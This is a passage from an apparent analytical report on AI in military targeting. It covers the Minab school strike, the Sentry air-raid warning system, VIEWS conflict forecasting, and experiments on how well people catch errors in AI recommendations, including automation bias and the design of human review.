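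The account of the 2019 note, the later reviews and the ignored warnings therefore still comes from press reports based largely on unnamed officials. The reports agree on the main point, that the US relied on outdated information, but they do not establish who selected the entry for the first day, what that person saw, or whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

The senators asked for a plan of corrective actions by 20 July. Kaine asked Hegseth to explain by 14 August what procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. In May, Cooper publicly defended the existing system and did not describe a new one. The Antiwar.com post *‘Have You Investigated Those Claims’ of Civilians Killed by US in Iran?* quotes his testimony to senators: "We follow all the procedures." He told them he was "passionate" about preventing civilian harm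 and invited them to the command's headquarters in Florida to see how its targeting works.

If staff did follow every procedure in the Minab strike, the procedures allowed a school to remain on the target list for years after an analyst had identified it. If they did not, Central Command would have to explain which step they skipped. Either answer would help prevent another such strike, but the remedies differ. Better-connected databases, for example, would address the lost note but would do little about staff who see a warning and proceed anyway.

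Cooper also told the senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation" from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. This figure cannot serve as an error rate, because the military opens an investigation only when it learns of possible harm and takes the report seriously. When a senator asked about reports that US forces had bombed 22 schools, Cooper said that nothing had corroborated them. Hegseth had also spent the previous year cutting the programmes meant to reduce civilian casualties. If an outdated record caused a strike on an ordinary house, with no website or murals, the error might never be discovered.

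## Tools built to warn and protect civilians

The software used in Gaza, Somalia and Iran helped armed forces find targets. Similar methods can warn civilians that a plane is coming, show aid agencies where fighting may break out, or hold back a strike on a protected building, as the automated checks proposed after Minab would. A warning tool can reasonably act on evidence far too weak to justify a strike, because an unnecessary siren sends a family to the basement for an hour, while a missed warning can get them killed.

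### Sentry: a few minutes' notice of an air strike

Hala Systems, a company founded by two Americans and a Syrian programmer, began developing Sentry in 2016 for people in opposition-held Syria. At the time, the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, spread word of approaching planes by walkie-talkie and switched on sirens by hand. These warnings were slow and reached few people.

Sentry relies partly on people watching the sky. South China Morning Post's *The secret app known as 'Sentry'* describes teachers, engineers and farmers who worked eight-hour shifts. Some lived near Russian or Syrian air bases. When an aircraft appeared, they entered its location, direction and, if possible, type in a phone app. Acoustic sensors hidden in treetops and on tall buildings recorded engine noise, which helped establish the plane's speed and model. Machine-learning programs also searched news sites and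 social media.

The software combined sightings of a plane into a track and compared it with earlier flights to predict where and when the plane would strike. For example, if planes that left a certain base and turned over a certain village had usually gone on to bomb the same town, a new plane on that route would be a reason to warn the town. Sentry issued a warning only after it received several credible reports. Million Lives Club's *Sentry*, which is Hala's own description, also mentions a "trust score" for reports. The score was still a prototype when a major grant for the project ended in 2020.

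The alerts went out through sirens, radio stations, Facebook and Telegram. Hospitals also had coloured lights, according to *Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023). Yellow meant a plane was 25 to 50 kilometres away and might attack, red meant the hospital itself was probably the target, and blue meant a bomb had hit nearby and staff should expect casualties.

Hale and colleagues give the warning time as eight minutes or more. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 100 kilometres in eight minutes, so a warning that early depends on someone noticing the plane around take-off. Eight minutes also leaves little time for a human to approve the alarm. If an officer took two minutes to confirm each one, that would use a quarter of the warning time. Hale and colleagues don't describe an approval step, and say that the software's analysis triggers the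 alarms.

People on the ground decide how to respond to a Sentry alarm. Hurras, an organisation with schools in the region, recorded 75 alarms and 18 evacuations in the second half of 2021. Staff chose whether to leave the building or shelter under desks based on how much time remained. The alarms needed no human approval, but Sentry still served as a decision aid for staff.

Hurras also said that Sentry had detected every attack on its facilities in advance. This is evidence that Sentry missed few attacks, but it does not show how many alarms were false. The schools came under attack one to five times a month, or 6 to 30 times in half a year, compared with 75 alarms. The false-alarm rate remains unknown because some of those alarms may have been for planes that bombed a neighbouring area, and one attack could have set off alarms at several schools.

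### How many lives it saved

Hala compared death rates from air strikes in Eastern Ghouta and Idlib in 2017 and 2018 and concluded that timely warnings reduced deaths by 20 to 30 per cent. It used the lower figure for 2019 and 2020 and estimated that Sentry had saved 106 lives and prevented 363 injuries during the grant period. If the 20 per cent reduction applied to all the strikes Hala counted, about 530 people would have died without warnings and 424 died with them.

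Hale and colleagues did not check Hala's method. Strikes with a warning may differ from strikes without one in other ways, which would distort any comparison between them. Suppose that warnings had no effect, and that a daytime strike killed an average of 7 people and a night strike 12, because more people were at home asleep. Observers see less in the dark, so 80 per cent of the strikes with a warning might be daytime ones, but only 40 per cent of those without. The strikes with a warning would then kill 8 people on average and the others 10, a difference of 20 per cent even though the warnings saved nobody.

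Comparing strikes on the same town at the same time of day would remove this problem. Researchers could also use internet outages, which silence some alarms without stopping the planes, but they would have to exclude any outages the bombing caused.

Sentry probably saved some lives, though how many is uncertain. A few minutes' warning is enough to get children away from windows, and in a survey of 3,033 people, 89 per cent of those who received Sentry's warnings said they used them to act, for example by finding a safer place, warning others or looking for more information. Local partners all found the alarms faster and more reliable than anything they had used before.

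The funder had hoped to save 1,217 lives. Hale and colleagues rightly consider this a poor target, because the number of lives saved depends on how often planes attack. The same 20 per cent reduction in deaths saves 200 people when 1,000 would otherwise have died, and 20 when 100 would have.

### When to sound the alarm

Suppose that p is the probability of an attack, C is the cost of a false alarm and L is the harm that a true warning averts. A warning averts L if the attack comes and wastes C if it does not. It is worth giving when the expected benefit, p × L, is greater than the expected waste, (1 − p) × C. This is the same as:

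p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 per cent, so people should take shelter even when an attack will almost certainly not happen.

The threshold depends on what the warning asks people to do. The costs in the table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Response | C | L | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils shelter under their desks | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The school evacuates | 10 | 190 | 5% |
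| A hospital moves patients out of intensive care | 60 | 140 | 30% |

Moving a very sick patient is itself dangerous, so a hospital needs stronger evidence than a school does before evacuating. With Sentry's coloured lights, a hospital could postpone routine operations on yellow and start moving patients only on red.

L includes only the part of the bomb's harm that the warning can prevent. It may be close to zero in a camp with no shelter, or when the siren sounds ten seconds before the bomb hits.

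If a town sounds the siren whenever the risk reaches 1 per cent, it may hear up to 99 false alarms for every real one, and people will begin to ignore the siren. Users of Sentry told researchers that this happened when warnings were frequent, after years of air strikes had left people tired and apathetic. C therefore has to include the harm each false alarm does by making people slower to respond to the next one. If this adds 2 units to the 1 unit for sheltering under desks, C becomes 3 and the threshold rises to about 3 per cent.

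People can make these judgements in advance, when they have time to think and can ask the school or hospital how a false alarm would affect it. The software can then apply the threshold within seconds.

### Forecasting violence months ahead

Aid agencies need more notice than a siren gives, because food and staff can take months to move. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It produces new forecasts every month for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometres wide. The models are trained on data about past violence, politics, the economy and the climate.

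VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). Since wars tend to continue, repeating the previous year's list would also have got several right. The VIEWS score would be more informative if it were reported alongside the score for that simple method.

New wars are harder to predict, and warnings would be most useful for them. Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020) found in *ViEWS2020* that their earlier model had overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in peaceful countries. They added models trained on the outbreak of violence, and the revised system separated high-risk from low-risk countries better. Other forecasters have had difficulty too. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction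 Challenge* that most entries in a forecasting contest that the project ran did worse than a model that always predicted no change. PRIO reported that in the next contest, a benchmark model supplied by VIEWS was still ahead of all the competitors in February 2025.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because 99 per cent of squares have no conflict deaths in a given month. A model that always predicted no deaths would be 99 per cent accurate but would never warn anyone.

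Developers of rival models have tested VIEWS at this local level, and it performed poorly. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) compares forecasts with deaths between August 2024 and July 2025. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, VIEWS averaged 0.169 and the new model 0.576. The gap is smaller when measured by the typical size of the errors, and VIEWS was marginally ahead on that measure at two of the twelve forecast horizons. The test may have put VIEWS at a disadvantage because it counted deaths from all organised violence, while VIEWS's headline forecasts cover only conflicts that involve a state.

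*The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents another model that competes with VIEWS, gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. An agency that prepared for violence in all 19 would have wasted its effort in at least 12. If the seven were all among the 19, preparing everywhere would still have been worthwhile as long as each useful preparation averted more than 1.7 times the harm that a wasted one caused. This is a single example, chosen by the developers of a competing model.

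Timing is another weakness of conflict models. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports that its models were better at predicting where people would die than when. In one map square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the forecast gave violence a minuscule chance, but a significant number of people died.

Forecasters increasingly give a range of outcomes with a probability for each, because an average can hide the outcome that matters most. An average of 1.2 deaths a month could describe a district where one or two people die every month, or one with a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120. A planner who sees only the average will treat the two districts alike. In the second district, the 1 per cent chance could justify simple precautions, such as checking the radio network and agreeing on evacuation routes, but would not justify moving the whole population.

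### What agencies did with the forecasts

The VIEWS team mostly does not know how its forecasts affect decisions. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a progress report to a funder, reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, partly for internal planning. But these users rarely explain how, because of political sensitivities, and the team has "no means to ascertain" what decisions organisations make. The team does know that in 2025 more than 2,300 people downloaded its data over 5,500 times from a UN-run platform.

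CRAF'd (2026), a fund that supports VIEWS and other crisis data projects, says the data it pays for help to inform more than $12 billion of crisis funding a year. That figure covers hundreds of datasets, and an agency can be "informed" by a forecast without changing what it does. To find out whether VIEWS made a difference, someone would have to record what planners intended before they saw the forecast and what they did afterwards.

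A project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) could make the connection easier to trace. The project aims to create a financing scheme that uses a conflict index, based on VIEWS forecasts, to help trigger funding before a food crisis. The FAO had not launched the scheme when PRIO reported on it in February 2026. Automation is easier to defend here than in targeting, because a false trigger sends money to a district that needs it less, while a committee that meets too late may miss the planting season. But a false trigger also takes money from other districts, which may include one where the model failed to predict a new conflict.

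The effect of tools that forecast displacement is also hard to measure. The form PRIO reported on includes a sample answer, written to show grantees what the funder wants, about Akobo County in South Sudan. In it, a model predicts that people will soon flee, an agency brings together more than 200 local leaders, young people and officials for talks, and 2,800 fewer people leave than in neighbouring areas. The sample includes no tool name or accuracy figure, so it is not evidence that a tool worked. Even a real result like this could mean either that the talks prevented violence or that the forecast was wrong and there would have been no violence anyway.

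An agency with more high-risk districts than it can help could choose at random which ones receive talks, then compare how many people flee from the districts in each group. The districts without talks would show how often the forecasts came true, and the difference between the groups would show what the talks achieved.

### Software that could hold back a strike

Armed forces could also use AI to look for reasons not to attack. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) of CNA, an American research organisation, asked how AI could protect civilians, at a time when most of the debate was about preventing it from harming them. Their proposals include software that detects civilians near a target and software that checks targets against protected sites.

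Staff may estimate that an attack on an empty road will kill no civilians, but a family may then walk into view while the crew is watching the target vehicle. Software that kept searching the rest of the picture could alert the crew. It should have a low threshold for alerts, because a one-minute pause usually does little harm, whereas failing to detect a child can be fatal. The software could also suspend the attack until someone has looked at the alert.

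CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* bases its case on more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations, which the researchers sorted into 12 ways civilians come to harm. This is a sensible starting point because it directs developers to mistakes that armies actually make. The analysis can't show how much of that harm a tool would have prevented, because that also depends on whether crews notice the alerts and believe them.

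CNA (2022) describes some of the applications as building on existing techniques. An algorithm that finds a person in the bushes, as Maven's did in Somalia, could in principle find a bystander. But RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) still urged the US Defense Department to use social media analysis to assess risks to civilians. The success it cites came from a training exercise in which a team used such analysis to discover a planned ambush and steer soldiers away. A field evaluation of a civilian detector would need the same strike-by-strike records as a study of Maven, including records of attacks that crews called off.

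Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites an argument that the legal duty of constant care includes efforts to use new technology such as AI to give planners more information. If that is correct, an army that had a reliable detector but left it switched off might have to justify that decision.

### Why a strike is not a siren in reverse

When the decision is whether to attack a doubtful target, acting wrongly usually does more harm than wrongly waiting, which is the reverse of the siren case. A mistaken attack kills civilians, while waiting usually only lets a fighter get away for the time being. Suppose q is the probability that the target is military, A is the harm of attacking civilians by mistake, and B is the benefit of attacking a real military target. The reasoning used for the siren would favour an attack only if q is greater than A / (A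 + B). If A is 99 times B, the threshold is 99 per cent.

This is a good argument for making sirens automatic and requiring a person's decision before a strike, but the formula is not the legal test. If a wanted commander were valuable enough for B to equal A, the formula would favour killing someone who was as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The law presumes civilian status without balancing costs, and a target's value does not reduce doubt about who someone is. That value counts in the proportionality assessment.

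Lawyers disagree about how much uncertainty counts as doubt, and no percentage settles the question. Still, a developer who builds a cost formula into targeting software would be answering a question that is not part of the legal test.

### Who gets the warning, and who holds the data

A warning system can work well on average and still fail to reach the people in most danger. Sentry did not warn of artillery, mortars or missiles, and internet outages could disrupt it. Only 27 per cent of the people surveyed subscribed to it on their phones. Most people could hear a siren from home, but those who had fled from elsewhere were less likely to. They also often did not know where the shelters were, and residents did not always welcome them. Elderly and disabled people depended on relatives who might have several children to carry.

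Women faced obstacles that better aircraft tracking would not remove. Many had no phone of their own. Some lost time because they had to dress modestly before going outside or were reluctant to enter a shelter crowded with men. Male relatives sometimes pressed women to stay indoors. Women said they trusted information more when it came from other women, and they wanted some of it in forms that did not need the internet. Hala recruited female observers and outreach workers, held women-only training sessions in places such as sewing workshops and maternity hospitals, and planned its radio broadcasts with women's lack of phones in mind. The White Helmets added sirens where displaced people had settled.

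These changes came from asking people what happened after the alarm, which flight data cannot show. VIEWS has had much less of this input. PRIO rated the involvement of local and national actors as "slight", and its main example was a single workshop on Yemen. Forecasts for squares 55 kilometres wide may be more useful to an agency's head office than to a village. Before an agency decides how to respond to a forecast, though, residents could tell it which road floods or which market everyone will have to cross.

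The data that make warnings possible can also endanger people. Some Syrian schools and clinics feared that a Sentry device would transmit a signal and lead bombers to them. Their fear is understandable, since a list of hospitals with alarms would help anyone who wanted to bomb them. Observers ran a more immediate risk, because a report of a plane taking off reveals that someone is watching the base, and several observers said that threats from pro-government militias were common. A system like this should therefore store locations only as precisely and for as long as necessary, and keep observers' names separate from their reports. These limits conflict somewhat with another of Hala's aims, preserving evidence for war-crimes trials.

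Observers also contributed information the sensors did not provide. On 4 April 2017 a spotter named Mahmoud al-Hasna picked up a pilot's radio signal. He had followed the squadron's commander for months, knew what kind of mission the pilot flew, and told the network that the plane was carrying chemicals. Minutes later, aircraft dropped nerve gas on the town of Khan Sheikhoun and killed scores of people. Hala was still introducing Sentry, and co-founder John Jaeger said it was unclear whether the warning had saved anyone.

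Hasna died in 2018, and the next day reports of planes began coming from his account again. Hala's staff were puzzled until his widow explained that their seven-year-old son had picked up the phone. The boy was trying to help, but a militia that seized the phone could have used it to empty a town with false alarms or, if the app showed other observers' reports, to learn what they were seeing. Requiring several independent reports protects against a single false one, as long as trusted observers still have the other phones.

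## Experiments on whether people correct a wrong machine

For most of the strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran, nobody outside the armed forces knows which of the software's outputs were wrong or how often a person caught the errors. In an experiment, researchers choose which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they can count how often people correct them. They can also compare two designs on the same cases by asking one group to approve the machine's answer and another to think about the case first.

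### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong half the time, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same ten rounds in a 2022 survey across nine countries.

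The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). These percentages understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, because it was right in about half of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

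Even these rates include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to its answer. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. If people were as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets abandoned an initially correct answer about 11 per cent of the time, and members of the public about 35 per cent.

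Some of this gap may reflect skill at recognising aircraft, since people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. They suggest that military education explains it, but accept that they cannot prove this. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they controlled for which group a person was in. The cadets were also volunteers, and took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

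The study's counts do not support its claim that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. It reports 229 such rejections by cadets, but only about 258 of their 516 rounds can have included correct advice. Since most cadets could identify the aircraft unaided, many of these "rejections" must be cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

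Cadets responded to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Responding to such descriptions would be useful in real work if they were accurate, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets had no way to find out.

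### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people's reliance on AI varies with their background in it (knowledge, familiarity and experience). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to be the most overconfident, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

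The curve had the expected shape. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so it does not show that a short AI course would make staff more gullible or that a long one would correct this. Few respondents were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

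The curve also measures switching, which may correct a mistake or create one. A smaller part of the data separates the two. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge of AI helps.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people followed a human analyst more readily than an AI when both were well tested, but followed the AI more readily when both were half-trained. Replacing the AI with a human analyst would therefore not stop people from accepting bad advice.

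### Random advice about whom to kill

Other participants deferred to the machine much more often. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, some with an enemy symbol and some with a civilian one. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its assessment, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

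The robot's answers were random, and it had told everyone that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, people reversed their identifications 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41.3 per cent online. People reversed their identifications nearly as often for a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box as for a humanlike one that talked and gestured.

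People whose first answer was "civilian" were less willing to change it than people whose first answer was "enemy", so they seem to have taken the killing seriously. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although its agreement carried no information. An officer who has seen a database, a program and a colleague all agree may become more confident in the same way.

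Participants in the aircraft study could compare the picture with a guide, while those in the drone study had to rely on a fading memory. This probably explains much of the difference between the results, though the samples and tasks also differed in other ways. An officer who sees a label and a score without the evidence behind them is more like the participants in the drone study.

### Is the pair better than the better of the two?

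Evidence that people sometimes follow a wrong machine does not settle whether they are worth including in the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people without it, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, and a value of 0.64 puts the average assisted person ahead of roughly 74 per cent of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23.

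The result depended on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier experiment:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
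| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the machine.

The comparison is a little unfair to the pair because it picks the better performer after the results are known. An army has to choose in advance, and the better performer may change. For example, Maven recognised far fewer tanks in snow.

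Those experiments mostly predate current language models. In an October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is promising for decision aids, but studies that divide the work may differ in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

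### How good a reviewer has to be

A short calculation shows why adding a person to a good machine so often lowers accuracy. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the machine is right in a share a of cases. The reviewer overrides a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is:

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

This is higher than a only if w / r is greater than a / (1 − a). The reviewer therefore has to override wrong answers much more often than right ones, and the required ratio rises steeply as the machine becomes more accurate.

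| Machine's accuracy | How many times as often the reviewer must override wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 75% | More than 3 |
| 90% | More than 9 |
| 95% | More than 19 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

In recent experiments, reviewers mostly fail to improve on the AI's accuracy because they override too much correct advice and too little wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 per cent of cases. Participants overrode 28 per cent of its correct advice and 39 per cent of its incorrect advice, a ratio of 1.4. If every override of incorrect advice led to the right answer, participants were right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had accepted all the advice.

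*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a careful designer would send to a person. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion usually failed to find the right answer. This failure would matter less for an attack, because an officer can refuse to strike a building without knowing what it is.

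*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported better results with a tool for checking whether a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. The tool alone did better than unassisted people on every legal requirement. People using it still caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did better than the tool alone. They may have done so well because they had definite requirements to check.

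Accuracy is also the wrong measure for many of these decisions, since it counts every error equally. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be useful.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would catch errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Suppose officers did as well when reviewing 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 50 were mistaken. They would stop 22 of the mistaken strikes and approve the other 28, but they would also stop 95 sound ones. The share of correct decisions would fall from 95 to about 88 per cent. The review would still reduce harm overall if a mistaken strike were more than about 4.3 times as bad as calling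 off a sound one.

The same reviewer could do a lot of damage to a warning system. If 950 of 1,000 sirens were justified and the reviewer could cancel any of them, they would prevent 22 false alarms but silence 95 real warnings.

### Approving an answer, or forming one first

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing an approval design with a decision aid. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case.

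One group saw the AI's rating first and pressed a button to confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. A second experiment, with 260 people, used nine clearer cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them.

| When the AI was wrong | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
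| Own judgement correct (first experiment) | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying (first experiment) | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Correct in all three cases when confirming or modifying (second experiment) | 29.5% | 31.3% |

Thinking first clearly helped people reach a correct judgement, but most of the benefit disappeared when they saw the AI's wrong rating. The first experiment still found a 9-point difference, but with so few people this could easily be chance, and the true effect could be anything from about 7 points worse to 25 points better. The second experiment found almost no difference.

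In the first experiment, only 25 of 150 people accepted the wrong rating. The results imply that another 67 chose "medium", so the AI's main effect was to make people who had read clear evidence unsure. An officer deciding on a strike can't choose "medium", so the effect of that doubt depends on the rules. If officers must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, then a wrong "fighter" label that only makes them unsure won't lead to an attack, but a wrong "civilian" label that makes them unsure will still let a fighter go.

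A decision aid should keep the user's first judgement. If an officer writes "school" and changes it to "naval building" after seeing the software's label, another person should review the change. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process in which the person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and a third party settles disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

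Suppose an analyst is right about 80 per cent of buildings and the software about 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 buildings, they agree on 740 and are right about 720 of those. The other 260 go to a third person. If that person is right 85 per cent of the time, the final answers are right for 941 buildings, compared with 900 for the software alone. But an analyst has to study every building properly, which gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The method also fails if the analyst and the software rely on the same outdated database, because they will agree on the same mistakes.

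Older research on automation suggests another reason to leave more of the work with the person. Onnasch and Wickens (2013) combined 18 studies in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, they found that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of what is going on and worse at recovering when the automation fails. An approval design may therefore look better than a decision aid in tests with few failures.

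### Other remedies

The evidence on whether **explanations** help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. This may explain some of the inconsistency. For example, a reviewer can confirm "This building had no fence in 2013 and has one now" in seconds if both images are attached, but has little to check in "This man changes phones often". *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while links to sources helped them tell the two apart.

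**Showing confidence** had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis either. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, however, describes results in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the exact phrasing mattered. Showing low confidence can only help with mistakes where the software's confidence is low. Patriot's display gave the crew no reason to doubt that the Tornado was a missile.

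Designs that **force people to think** include hiding the machine's answer at first and asking people for reasons to reject it. *AI Watchdog* concludes that, in single decisions, such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed with 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs did especially badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones users find most frustrating. Staff under pressure will look for ways around such designs.

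A **forced delay** is a similar measure. In a "diagnostic time-out", doctors stop and consider alternatives before settling on a diagnosis. This combines waiting with a task, so its success would not show that waiting alone helps. As at Minab, extra time should help only if the reviewer has something new to look at.

**General warnings** that the AI may be wrong are easy to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. They are not always enough, since most people in the drone study deferred to the robot even though it said it was fallible.

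**Planting known errors** is different because it measures how well reviewers catch mistakes. It can replace the guessed catch rate, c, in the earlier formula for wrong approvals, N × e × (1 − c), with a measured one. If reviewers of Lavender's 37,000 names had caught 44 per cent of the errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, about 2,070 wrong approvals would have remained instead of 3,700. An army needs to plant a fair number of errors to measure the rate precisely. With 50, a measured rate of 44 per cent could mean a true rate anywhere between about 30 and 58 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who are good at spotting a woman on a list of men may still miss a phone that has changed hands.

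Planted errors may also make people more careful, but this is less certain, and they could make people distrust good advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated probabilities with recommendations from an AI. When the AI contradicted a view that a participant held strongly and barely changed, the participant revised their estimate on the next task only 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent otherwise. Some of this difference may be because stubborn people have more of these clashes. Telling reviewers promptly which errors were planted would at least stop them from blaming the software for mistakes it did not make.

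A remedy can also change behaviour without improving judgement. The different ways of presenting advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. If staff reject more recommendations after a design change, they may simply have become more suspicious. Evaluators therefore have to report both the share of wrong recommendations that people reject and the share of right recommendations that they reject.

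### From the laboratory to a targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to do the identification task differently. The later cadet study provides a reason, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But cadets also differ from targeting staff, because they had not spent months using one system and were not under pressure from a commander to produce more targets by the evening.

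The rewards and penalties were also small. The cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for completing the survey. Real stakes might make people more careful, and Horowitz and Kahn note earlier findings that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. But an officer who believes that hesitating will get soldiers killed may instead be wary of rejecting the algorithm's advice.

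People probably catch more of the machine's errors in these experiments than they would in real work, because the machine is wrong so often. The AI was wrong half the time in the aircraft study and a third of the time in the criminal cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system in this way. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce the experience of working for months with a machine that is nearly always right.

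In all the main experiments, people responded to a machine's output. None tested the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss what the machine does not flag. Jamieson and Skraaning have broader reservations about using experiments, including the 18 studies that Onnasch and Wickens combined, to predict performance in complex systems. They prefer to learn from complex work itself.

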